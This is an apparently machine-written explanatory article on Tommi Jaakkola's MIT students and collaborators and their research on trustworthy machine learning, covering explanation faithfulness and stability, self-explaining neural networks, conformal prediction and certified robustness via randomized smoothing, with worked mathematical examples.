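# Tommi Jaakkola's students and collaborators and their influence on trustworthy machine learning

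## Who worked with Tommi Jaakkola, and what did they try to guarantee?

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of when and why people can rely on a model's predictions. A modern neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, and engineers can rarely tell from those numbers why the network gave one answer or when it will give a wrong one. Researchers have therefore looked for properties they can define exactly and then prove or measure. Between about 2016 and 2024, a group of researchers around Tommi Jaakkola, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on three problems of this kind: when to trust an explanation of a prediction, when a prediction stays the same despite small changes to the input, and how to bound a model's error rate.

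Jaakkola holds a chair in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT. He graduated from Helsinki University of Technology in 1992 and received his doctorate in computational neuroscience from MIT in 1997, according to MIT Professional Education's *Tommi S. Jaakkola* page. Trustworthiness is a fairly small part of his work. Since 2022, the publications listed by his group at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) have mostly been about generative models, many of them for designing molecules and proteins.

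### The five researchers

David Alvarez-Melis and Guang-He Lee were Jaakkola's doctoral students. Alvarez-Melis's CV lists Jaakkola as the advisor for his doctorate, which ran from 2014 to 2019. His thesis was about optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Alongside it he wrote papers on explanation, including a 2018 paper on self-explaining neural networks, which predict by weighting a few concepts and present those weights as the explanation. He went on to Microsoft Research and is now an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard, where the Kempner Institute's *David Alvarez-Melis* page also lists him as associate faculty.

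Lee completed his thesis in June 2021 with Jaakkola as advisor. He seems to have started elsewhere in the laboratory, since an undated biography, the Irving T. Ho Foundation's *Guang-He Lee*, lists him in Dina Katabi's networking group. The CV of Alvarez-Melis, another of Jaakkola's students, lists three papers that he, Lee and Jaakkola wrote together in 2018 and 2019. Jaakkola's page of former students gives Lee's employer as Citadel, the investment firm. Lee may have moved since, because that page still lists as current students several people whom the group's page lists as graduates.

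Sources differ on whether Jaakkola was Adam Fisch's advisor. MIT's record of Fisch's September 2023 thesis lists two advisors, Jaakkola and Regina Barzilay, an MIT professor who formerly worked on natural language processing and now works on drug discovery and clinical AI. On his home page, however, Fisch writes that Barzilay advised him and that he "also worked closely with" Jaakkola, and a CV from late in his doctorate lists only Barzilay as his advisor. Tal Schuster and Victor Quach were Barzilay's students. MIT lists her as the sole advisor for Schuster's September 2021 thesis and Quach's June 2023 thesis, and Schuster describes his doctorate the same way. Fisch and Schuster are now research scientists at Google DeepMind.

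Jaakkola's list of forty former students and postdocs includes Alvarez-Melis and Lee but not the other three. The subject those three worked on does not explain their absence, because the list includes Bracha Laufer, who wrote a paper with Fisch, Barzilay and Jaakkola on controlling several kinds of error at once.

Fisch, Schuster and Quach are connected to Jaakkola through joint work. Fisch's CV lists five papers from 2021 and 2022 by Fisch, Schuster, Jaakkola and Barzilay, three of them with "conformal prediction" in the title. Quach wrote *Blank Language Models*, on a method for filling gaps in text, with both professors in 2020. In 2023 he led *Conformal Language Modeling*, which all five wrote with two other co-authors and which puts an error guarantee on generated text. The uncertainty work therefore comes from a circle around both professors, and calling the researchers "Jaakkola's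 students" would give him credit that mostly goes to Barzilay in MIT's records. Fisch and Schuster also did some of the work without either professor. They wrote *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* with colleagues at Google, and *Conformal Risk Control* with Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and Lihua Lei, according to MIT CSAIL's *Conformal Prediction* page.

### A loan, an altered image and a medical report

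Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. The bank might answer with an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. These numbers are easy to find for a model that only adds up weighted features. Say the model adds 2 points for every €10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for every missed payment, and approves any total above zero. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and four missed payments gets 8 points for income and loses 12 for missed payments, for a total of −4. The attribution is (+8, −12), which matches exactly how the model calculated its answer.

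A deep network has no fixed weights of this sort. The effect of income may depend on age, on debt and on everything else in the application, so an attribution method has to estimate the contributions, and two methods can disagree. The result may look sensible to everyone involved and still misdescribe what the model relied on. A second applicant with almost the same figures might also receive the same refusal and quite different reasons. An attribution carries no guarantee by itself, and Alvarez-Melis, Lee and Jaakkola tried to say what properties a good one must have and to build models that have them. (Researchers on language models also use "attribution" for something unrelated, the linking of generated text to supporting sources. Schuster's later papers, on Google Research's *Tal Schuster* page, use it that way.)

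Altered images are a security problem because changes too small to see in a photograph of a road sign can make a classifier label it "speed limit" instead of "stop". An engineer can search for such changes, but failing to find one does not show that none exists, and there are too many possibilities to check them all. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has more than 71,000 digits.

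A robustness certificate takes the place of the search. It is a proof that no change to an input within a stated size can alter the prediction. In symbols, a classifier f has a certificate of radius r at the input x if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Someone has to choose how to measure size. It could be the largest change to any one pixel, the total distance across all pixels or, for text, the number of words replaced, and a useful certificate under one measure may be worth little under another. Nor does a certificate bear on whether the prediction was right. A classifier that answers "stop" to every picture has a certificate of unlimited radius at every input. Lee's certificates apply to randomized smoothing, a procedure that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer.

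In the third case, a hospital uses software to draft reports on chest X-rays, and the radiologist wants to know how often the drafts are wrong. The model's confidence is a poor guide, because ordinary training doesn't ensure that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled examples to build sets of answers that contain a correct one at a chosen rate, and the sets are larger when the model is weak. The radiologist might get three candidate drafts instead of one, with the assurance that in 90% of cases at least one of them is acceptable.

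Certificates and conformal sets protect against different failures. A certificate covers every allowed change to one input, including changes an attacker picks, but does not guarantee correctness. A conformal guarantee does concern correctness, but it applies across a stream of ordinary cases and does not protect against an attacker.

### Conformal prediction with 99 examples

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, needs a trained model and a calibration set, which is a set of held-out labelled examples used to set the threshold. With 99 such examples and a 10% error target, the procedure is as follows.

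1. Choose a score s(x, y) for how badly the answer y fits the input x. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the 99 calibration examples, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here n is the number of calibration examples, α is the error target, and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.
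4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most q.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the method keeps every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. For a new X-ray, if the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.55, fluid on the lung 0.30, normal 0.10 and a fracture 0.05, the set contains pneumonia and fluid.

The proof takes only a few lines. Put the score of the new case's correct answer, which nobody knows yet, together with the 99 calibration scores. That makes 100 scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score ranks 90th or lower, and the chance of that is 90 in 100. Ties between scores can only push the chance up, so in general

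P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The 90% guarantee holds even for a useless model, but that model's sets will contain most of the possible answers. The size of the calibration set does matter. With eight examples and a 10% error target, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to contain every possible answer to keep the guarantee.

The step about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and new examples would not change their joint probability. This is somewhat weaker than the usual statistical assumption of independent draws from one population, because it also holds for cards from a shuffled deck, which are not independent of one another. It fails when conditions change between calibration and use. If a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then buys a new scanner, or sends the software to a clinic with sicker patients, the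 90% guarantee no longer holds, and the method itself won't detect the change.

Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose 80% of patients have easy X-rays, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of them but only 70% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, as promised, but a patient with a difficult X-ray has a 30% chance that the right answer is missing. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. If the examples are independent and no scores are tied, the long-run rate that a hospital gets from one fixed set of 99 examples varies around 90%, depending on the set, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More calibration data reduces that variation but doesn't correct the lower rate for patients with difficult X-rays.

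Conformal prediction predates the MIT work. Schuster's *Robust and Efficient Deep Learning for Misinformation Prevention* (2021) presents extensions to the framework, which he used to decide how much computation each input needs when a system checks claims against sources. Fisch's *Conformal Methods for Efficient and Reliable Deep Learning* (2023) also aimed to reduce computation while bounding error, mainly in language tasks but also in computer vision, drug discovery and medicine. Quach's *Generative Modeling with Guarantees* (2023) applied conformal methods to generated text, including radiology reports. The thesis also covers removing identifying details from data, where Quach relaxed the strict guarantee of differential privacy (a mathematical limit on what released data can reveal about any one person) to keep the data useful.

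### Formal properties or human judgement

In *Building Transparent Models*, Lee (2021) opposed relying on people to judge whether explanations make sense. He instead set out to build models with specified formal properties. He wrote that such methods are particularly suited to situations that require factual verification and to those where people find it hard to judge an explanation, such as with superhuman models.

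In the first situation, the loan applicant or a court wants to know what the model did, and a panel may be convinced by a false explanation. In the second, the judges know less than the model. If a chess program far stronger than any grandmaster explains a move by a feature that grandmasters think is irrelevant, their disapproval could mean that the explanation is wrong or that they have missed something about chess. Asking more grandmasters won't settle which. A formal property can be checked in both situations.

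Lee worked on three such properties. The first was that the model belongs to a readable class, oblique decision trees, which he trained using neural networks. Each branch of such a tree tests a weighted sum of features, such as whether income minus twice the debt is above some figure. The second was local simplicity, meaning that a network behaves like a weighted sum near each input, so the arithmetic of the loan example holds there. The third was the robustness certificate.

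The argument is limited because someone must still choose the property. A network can be perfectly linear around an input of 150,528 pixel values without helping its user understand it, and whether an explanation helps a loan applicant depends on the applicant. Alvarez-Melis also took this human side seriously. He spent the summer of 2018 at Microsoft Research working on what his CV calls "robust and human-like interpretability", and in 2019 he published a workshop paper on human-oriented explanations with his mentors there. Lee's argument is strongest where human judgement is unreliable, and he claimed only that his methods suit such cases particularly well.

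### What counts as standard

An idea is standard if maintained toolkits include it, or if researchers with no tie to its authors routinely use it or build on it. The toolkits must be maintained because authors often publish code with a paper and then stop updating it, whereas a toolkit's maintainers have to keep each method working and have some reason to drop methods nobody uses. A single follow-up study doesn't count as routine use. The test measures adoption, so an idea can pass it and still have serious faults.

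Citation counts are not enough to show influence. A researcher may cite a paper to acknowledge a problem, to criticise the method, or to include it in a list of ten others, and each of these citations counts the same as one from someone who used the method. A citation can also credit the wrong work. For example, someone who runs plain split conformal prediction on a language model and cites Fisch has adopted the older framework, and perhaps nothing that Fisch added.

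Another difficulty is that some citations come from collaborators. Jaakkola's group lists a 2025 paper on deciding when a language model has reasoned for long enough and a 2026 paper on conformal methods for the same kind of reasoning. Jaakkola, Bates and others wrote both, and Bates also co-wrote *Conformal Risk Control*. The two papers are good evidence that the work continues at MIT, but they are no evidence of independent use.

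## When can an explanation of a model's decision be trusted?

Whether to trust an explanation depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model relied on. This is hard to check in a deep network because there is no list of true reasons to compare the explanation against. To get around this, Jaakkola and his collaborators built models that have to predict from their own explanations, and looked for defects in explanations that anyone can measure from outside the model.

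Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the first such model in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They trained two networks together. One selects words from a text, and the other makes its prediction from those words alone. Training penalizes wrong predictions, long selections and selections scattered across the text, so the model learns to pick out a few short phrases. It doesn't need examples of good selections, or rationales, to learn this.

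Lei and his co-authors tested the model on beer reviews that came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it selected were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 81% for an attention model, which weights words by learned relevance, and 38% for a simpler classifier based on word pairs. For palate, the new model's figure fell to 80%. These percentages measure agreement with people. The argument that the selected words explain the model's prediction depends on the design, because the second network receives only those words. The other words can still affect the rating, though, by influencing which ones the first network selects.

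Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) criticized this approach in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They pointed out that it shows what the model uses but not how, because a complex network still turns the selected words into a rating. If the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", the reader can't tell whether "pleasant" or "ruby" raised the score, or by how much.

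### Measuring whether an explanation is stable

Many people can't replace the trained model they want explained, so they use a method that explains it without changing it. LIME, SHAP and gradient methods all produce attributions, which are scores for each input feature's influence on a prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Gradient methods such as saliency maps use the slope of the model's output with respect to each input number.

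In a workshop paper from the same year, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an attribution should hardly change when the input hardly changes. To measure this, write e(x) for the attribution at the input x. Their score is

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x.

A local Lipschitz ratio divides how far the explanation moves by how far the input moves. Suppose the input moves by 0.1 and the explanation goes from (2, −1) to (1, 0). That is a move of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so the ratio is about 14. The second feature used to count against the outcome and now has no effect. If the explanation had only moved to (1.95, −0.95), the ratio would be about 0.7.

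The score has no passing threshold, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need care, because multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the score by ten. A low score doesn't imply that an explanation is faithful to the model, since a method that gave the same explanation for every input would get the best possible score, zero.

Finding the worst neighbour x′ is difficult because most explanation methods provide no gradient to follow and each evaluation is slow. The two researchers used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new point to try based on the results so far. They allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. A limited search can miss the worst neighbour, so LIME and SHAP may be less stable than their scores suggest. Tiny changes make little sense for the COMPAS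 data, a set of criminal defendants' records with mostly categorical features. There, the researchers compared real people in the test set who had similar records.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier on a toy problem, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a little random noise barely changed the classifier's probabilities but visibly changed the explanations, especially LIME's. Across the experiments, methods that query the model with altered inputs were less stable than gradient methods.

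Gradient methods had problems too. A network trained on ImageNet photographs gave a picture of a dog a 0.7308 probability of being a bull mastiff. The search found an almost indistinguishable picture with a probability of 0.7307 and a very different saliency map. The search took too much computation to repeat on many large images, so this example is a worst case for one of only a few photographs and does not show how often such changes happen.

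Part of the measured instability may also be noise. LIME draws random samples, so two runs on the same input can differ, and dividing by a very small distance magnifies the difference. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes agreement between similar inputs ("continuity") from agreement between repeated runs ("consistency"). The 2018 ratio mixes the two when the explanation method is random.

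### What if the model itself is unstable?

An unstable explanation may be a true report of an unstable model. Consider a model with one input whose output is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The output never strays more than 0.01 from x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. A saliency map reports the slope, so it would change wildly between neighbouring inputs and be right every time. Something similar may have happened with the dog, since two nearly equal probabilities don't show that the network's slopes were equal. (Lee's locally linear networks, which the next section covers, address this by changing the model.)

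Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains, and concluded that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants an exact account of what influenced the output, including background noise that matters for one picture and not for the next. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs to know which features the model uses consistently, so the explanation may have to be even more stable than the model. This is reasonable, but it means that a bad stability score is not always a fault, and that a user who wants a steadier explanation gives up some faithfulness to the model.

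Later mathematics supports the objection. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) proved that smooth models have stable SHAP explanations. In the simplest version of their result, if the output of a model with d features never changes by more than L per unit of distance, the ratio for exact SHAP values is at most 2√d × L. In the example above, d is 2 and the ratio is 14, so the bound is about 2.8 × L and L must be at least about 5. The model must be that steep somewhere, either near the two inputs or near copies of them with features removed. In their experiments, training models to be smoother also made the explanations more stable.

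According to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which maintains an online edition of the *Unifying VXAI* review, some later versions of the test compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's internal activations. These versions penalize an explanation less for changing when the activations have changed too.

### Building a self-explaining neural network

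The other 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set out to make stability part of the model. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN) starts from linear regression,

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ,

leaving out the constant term. Here θᵢ is the weight of feature i. As with the loan model in the previous section, people can read off each feature's contribution, provided that the feature means something to them.

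The first change is to let the weights depend on the input, so that f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ, and to compute them with a neural network. This makes the model about as powerful as any deep network, but without further restrictions it is no easier to understand. For instance, the model could set the first weight to F(x)/x₁, where F is any complicated function, and every other weight to zero. The sum would equal F(x) whenever x₁ isn't zero, and the explanation would always attribute the result to the first feature alone.

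The second change replaces raw features with a small number of concepts. A single pixel means little to a person, but a diagonal stroke may mean something. If hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present, the model becomes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x),

and the explanation consists of the concepts and their weights. Suppose the score for "this digit is a 7" uses two concepts, a diagonal stroke with presence 0.9 and weight 3, and a curved base with presence 0.2 and weight −2. The score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3. The stroke supports the answer and the curve counts slightly against it.

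For this reading to be right, the weights must behave like fixed coefficients near each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a gradient penalty to training,

‖∇f(x) − Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x)‖,

where ∇ means the slope with respect to the input. The first term is the model's real slope, and the sum is the slope it would have if the weights stayed still. By the product rule, the difference between them is Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), so the penalty discourages weights that change quickly. A setting called λ controls how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

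Experts can supply the concepts, such as the visual signs that doctors look for in a tumour. Otherwise SENN learns them with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses the input into a few numbers, which serve as the concepts, and the other tries to rebuild the input from them. Training also encourages SENN to represent each input with only a few concepts, to limit overlap between them. The learned concepts have no names, so the user has to guess what each one means by looking for what the training examples that activate it most have in common.

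The restrictions reduced accuracy only slightly on the datasets in the paper. On MNIST, SENN classified 99.11% of test digits correctly without the gradient penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried. On COMPAS it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. However, the COMPAS model used the raw features as its concepts, so that result doesn't show how learned concepts affect accuracy. MNIST is also an easy dataset, and the paper left larger images, speech and language for future work.

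SENN did much better than the other methods on stability, but the comparison favours it because its training penalized a closely related quantity. Dembinsky and colleagues warn more generally that a metric may stop being a reliable check once a method has been optimized for it. SENN's stability score is also calculated differently. It divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, while the scores for the other methods divide by the change in the input. SENN's score therefore improves if a tiny change to an image changes the concepts a lot but leaves the weights the same.

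Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, found such changes. They used the original code to train a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, then searched for altered digits that kept their label but had the concept values of another digit. In one case, the model still classified a 9 as a 9, but its concepts resembled those of a 2. The weights generally did not change. Across the test set, an altered digit's concepts were often closer to those of a digit from another class than ordinary digits' concepts are to those of others in their own class. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, a fairly generous limit that is nearly a third of the full range if pixels run from 0 to 1.

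Zheng and colleagues also attacked an earlier network that compares inputs with learned prototypes and has constant weights. Its explanations still changed, even though its stability score is zero, the best possible, for every input. These results seriously weaken SENN's claim of stable explanations, because the user reads the concepts and weights together and the gradient penalty stabilizes only the weights. They suggested training the concept network on altered inputs, or limiting how quickly the concepts can change.

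### Testing faithfulness by removing features

Stability alone can't establish faithfulness, so the SENN paper included a separate test. The test removes one feature at a time, measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls, and calculates the correlation between these drops and the attributions. If three features have attributions of 5, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, the correlation is about 0.99. A score near 1 means that removing features with higher attributions tends to lower the probability more.

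SENN makes removal simple, because setting a concept's weight to zero takes its term out of the sum. In the digit example, removing the stroke lowers the score by exactly 2.7. With other models, someone has to choose a replacement value, such as a black pixel, and the resulting input may be unlike any of the training data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore considered the test more reliable for SENN. The test is also easier for SENN to pass, because the explanation is the last step of the calculation. Passing doesn't show that the "stroke" concept responds to strokes.

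The test can fail badly when features duplicate one another, as Dembinsky and colleagues note for methods of this type. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if at least one of two payment records is clean, and an applicant has two clean records. An explanation assigns an importance of 5 to each record and 1 to a minor feature. Removing either record alone changes nothing, while removing the minor feature lowers the probability of approval by 0.02. The correlation between the assigned importance and the drop in probability is −1, the worst possible score, even though the explanation correctly identifies both records.

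Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) later compared three common criteria for faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria are sufficiency, which measures whether the chosen features are enough to produce the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether removing them weakens it. In the loan example, an explanation that names only one payment record scores perfectly on sufficiency because that record alone is enough for approval, but it fails on comprehensiveness because the model would still approve the loan without that record.

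Their proof doesn't cover the 2018 correlation, and it shows that conflicts are possible without showing how common they are. But it weakens any claim that a single number measures faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues think the general idea leaves some choices open, which people have to justify for each use. One of their examples is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes "several inequivalent ways" of measuring faithfulness.

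### Who uses these tests and SENN?

Both tests appear in software that other people maintain. The *Metrics* page of AIX360, IBM's explanation toolkit, lists two metrics: the faithfulness correlation, with the SENN paper as its reference, and a check of whether the model's performance rises as features are added in order of importance. Quantus, a larger toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the correlation as "Faithfulness Estimate" and the stability ratio as "Local Lipschitz Estimate".

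Scores from Quantus and IBM's toolkit are not interchangeable, because their tests of the same name are calculated differently. By default, Quantus compares only the rank order of the attributions and the drops, and it replaces removed features with black. DFKI lists the original test and IBM's version as using ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the numbers.

Outside researchers also use the faithfulness test. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used it to compare LIME, SHAP and a simple feature-removal method on 32 datasets. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses it. Neither paper checks whether the test measures faithfulness. For stability, Pereira and colleagues chose a rival metric from 2019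 that measures how much the explanation changes but does not divide that by the change in the input.

The stability ratio has more influence as a starting point. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with the first formal stability metric for explanations of single predictions, then criticizes it. DFKI calls the ratio one of the "classic metrics" in a group with 19 references. It places the faithfulness test in a group with some of the field's most influential metrics. DFKI's reference counts cover papers that proposed a metric or a variant, so they show how many researchers worked on an idea, not how many use it.

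SENN has mostly influenced the form of later models. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) call it "a pioneering study" of networks that compute a weight for each feature as part of the prediction. They classify it as an attribution method, although it also learns concepts. Later models in the SENN framework keep the weighted sum but, according to the survey, depart notably from the gradient constraint, which was meant to make the weights trustworthy.

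### Alvarez-Melis after MIT

Alvarez-Melis continued the work on explanation for a time at Microsoft Research. The workshop paper on human-oriented explanations that he published with his mentors there in 2019 used weight of evidence, an older statistical idea. The weight of evidence that a fact e gives to a hypothesis h is

log [P(e given h) / P(e given not h)].

If 80% of patients with a disease have a fever and 20% of other patients do, a fever multiplies the odds of the disease by 4, and its weight is log 4. A patient whose odds were 1 to 9 now has odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. The weights of several facts add up if each weight takes account of the facts before it, so the explanation has the same additive form as SENN. The explanation also compares the answer with an alternative, as people's explanations tend to do.

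In 2021 he and his Microsoft colleagues tried the method in a qualitative study with machine learning practitioners. The participants could use the explanations, though some struggled with background ideas such as the probability of a class before any evidence. Neither of the 2018 tests involved asking people whether they understood the explanations.

His thesis was on optimal transport, and in 2020 he and Nicolò Fusi, also at Microsoft, used it to define a distance between whole datasets. The method compares the examples in the two datasets, and treats two labels as close if their examples look alike. A short distance suggests that a model trained on one dataset will adapt well to the other. This can help an engineer choose training data, but unlike his work on interpretability, it doesn't explain a model's predictions.

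## How can a prediction be proved to survive small changes to its input?

A gradient explanation changes when the network's slope changes, so Lee first trained networks whose slope provably stays constant around each input. Later in 2019 he used randomized smoothing to prove that the prediction itself survives small changes to the input.

### Linear regions, witnesses and trees

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs. The possible inputs therefore divide into regions, and the network is exactly linear inside each one. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculated how far an input is from the edge of its region. For each unit, they divided the size of its value by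 the length of its slope with respect to the input, and the smallest result is the distance. A unit with value 0.5 and slope (3, −4), which has length 5, would switch after a move of 0.1.

They then added a term to training that pushes the edges of the linear regions farther from the input. On MNIST, the median distance rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.0297 when they let accuracy fall to 97%. Within that distance, a gradient explanation cannot change, but the prediction can, because a linear function may cross from one class to another. In the 97% model, some regions contained both 1s and 7s. The exact distance was impractical to compute for photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, so the researchers searched nearby images for the largest change in gradient. Training reduced the median of that change by only about 6%.

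Molecules and time series need a different definition of "nearby". *Functional Transparency for Structured Data* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2019) sets up training as a cooperative game between a neural network, which makes the predictions, and simple "witnesses", such as small decision trees. Each witness is fitted to imitate the network around one example, and training penalizes the network where the witness fails to do so. On Tox21, a set of 7,831 molecules with toxicity labels, the witnesses put 96.7% of pairs of test molecules in the same order as the network did, compared with 92.2% under ordinary training. The network also predicted toxicity slightly better. The guarantee is only approximate, because a witness can come close to the network without matching it.

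The third paper, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019), returned to linear regions. Because the slope is constant within each region, a model that predicts from the slope gives one fixed answer per region, as a decision tree does. Lee and Jaakkola proved that such networks and oblique decision trees can represent exactly the same functions. A network with M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so ordinary neural network training can fit trees that are otherwise very hard to fit. In predicting which of 41,127 molecules act against HIV, their single tree scored 0.728 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best earlier single-tree method scored 0.636, and a random forest, which averages many trees, scored 0.796. These trees can be hard to read. The deepest that Lee and Jaakkola tried had 12 levels, which means 4,095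 tests, each using up to 2,048 chemical features.

### The Gaussian certificate

The starting point for Lee's robustness certificates was *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). Their method takes any classifier, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and returns the class that wins the most noisy copies. Others had already proved weaker guarantees for this procedure. Cohen and his co-authors found the largest one possible. If the top class wins a share p of the noisy votes, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

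R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the curve below it. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise of σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64. The radius is a straight-line distance across all pixels, on a scale where each runs from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand of them by 8 steps out of 255.

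The formula doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it works for networks far too large for other methods of proof. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test images. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, each certificate also has a small chance of error, which Cohen and his co-authors set at 0.1%.

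Gaussian noise makes little sense for words or molecules. Adding 0.3 to a word is meaningless, and a molecule either contains a chemical group or does not. The natural way to measure a change is to count the features that differ. The Gaussian certificate still applies to yes/no features coded as 1 and 0, because changing r features moves the input a distance of √r. But a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover even one change, which moves the input a distance of 1.

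### Deriving the discrete certificate

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, replaced the Gaussian noise with noise suited to discrete data. The noise keeps each feature with a fixed probability and otherwise swaps it for another possible value at random. For example, it might keep each yes/no feature with probability 0.8 and flip it otherwise, and the top class might win 90% of the votes on noisy copies of the input. If an attacker then changes one feature, the certificate depends on the lowest share of votes the class could be left with.

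1. Group the possible noisy copies by likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that copy from the original input divided by the probability of getting it from the altered one. The features that the attacker left alone cancel out. If the changed feature shows its original value in the copy, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it shows the new value, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.
2. Imagine the worst classifier that still wins 90% on the original input. It wins on copies that are common for the original and rare for the altered input, so fill the group with the highest ratio first. That group uses up 80 of the 90 percentage points, and is worth only 20 points after the change.
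3. Put the remaining 10 points in the second group. Copies there are four times as common after the change, so these points become 40.

The class keeps at least 20 + 40 = 60% of the votes. That is more than half, so the prediction cannot change. With two changed features there are three groups:

| Changed features showing their original value | Share of copies from the original input | Share of copies from the altered input | Votes placed here | Worth after the change |
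|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 4% | 64 | 4 |
| One | 32% | 32% | 26 | 26 |
| Neither | 4% | 64% | 0 | 0 |

The bound is now 30%, so there is no certificate. The prediction may well survive two changes, but the vote share alone is not enough to prove that it does.

In general, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares of group i under the original and altered inputs, with the groups in order of falling ratio ηᵢ = aᵢ/bᵢ. If the votes run out in group H, the lowest possible share is

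b₁ + … + b_{H−1} + (p − a₁ − … − a_{H−1}) / η_H.

Setting this to one half gives the vote share that a certificate requires, which in the example is 87.5% for one change, 96.9% for two, 99.2% for three and 99.3% for four. The Gaussian method does worse with equivalent noise. Gaussian noise of σ ≈ 0.59 also flips each feature 20% of the time if the noisy values are rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1, but at a 90% vote share its radius is 0.76, which is too small to cover one change. The Gaussian proof has to cover classifiers that exploit the fractions in the noisy values, which rounding removes.

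The required share depends on how many features change, not which ones, so a computer can work it out once and reuse it for every input and model. This is quick for yes/no features, but for ImageNet, where each colour value has 256 possible levels, it took about four days for each combination of noise setting and number of changes. The probabilities are so small that Lee and his co-authors used exact whole-number arithmetic to keep rounding errors from invalidating the proof.

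### Why a tight bound can still be too cautious

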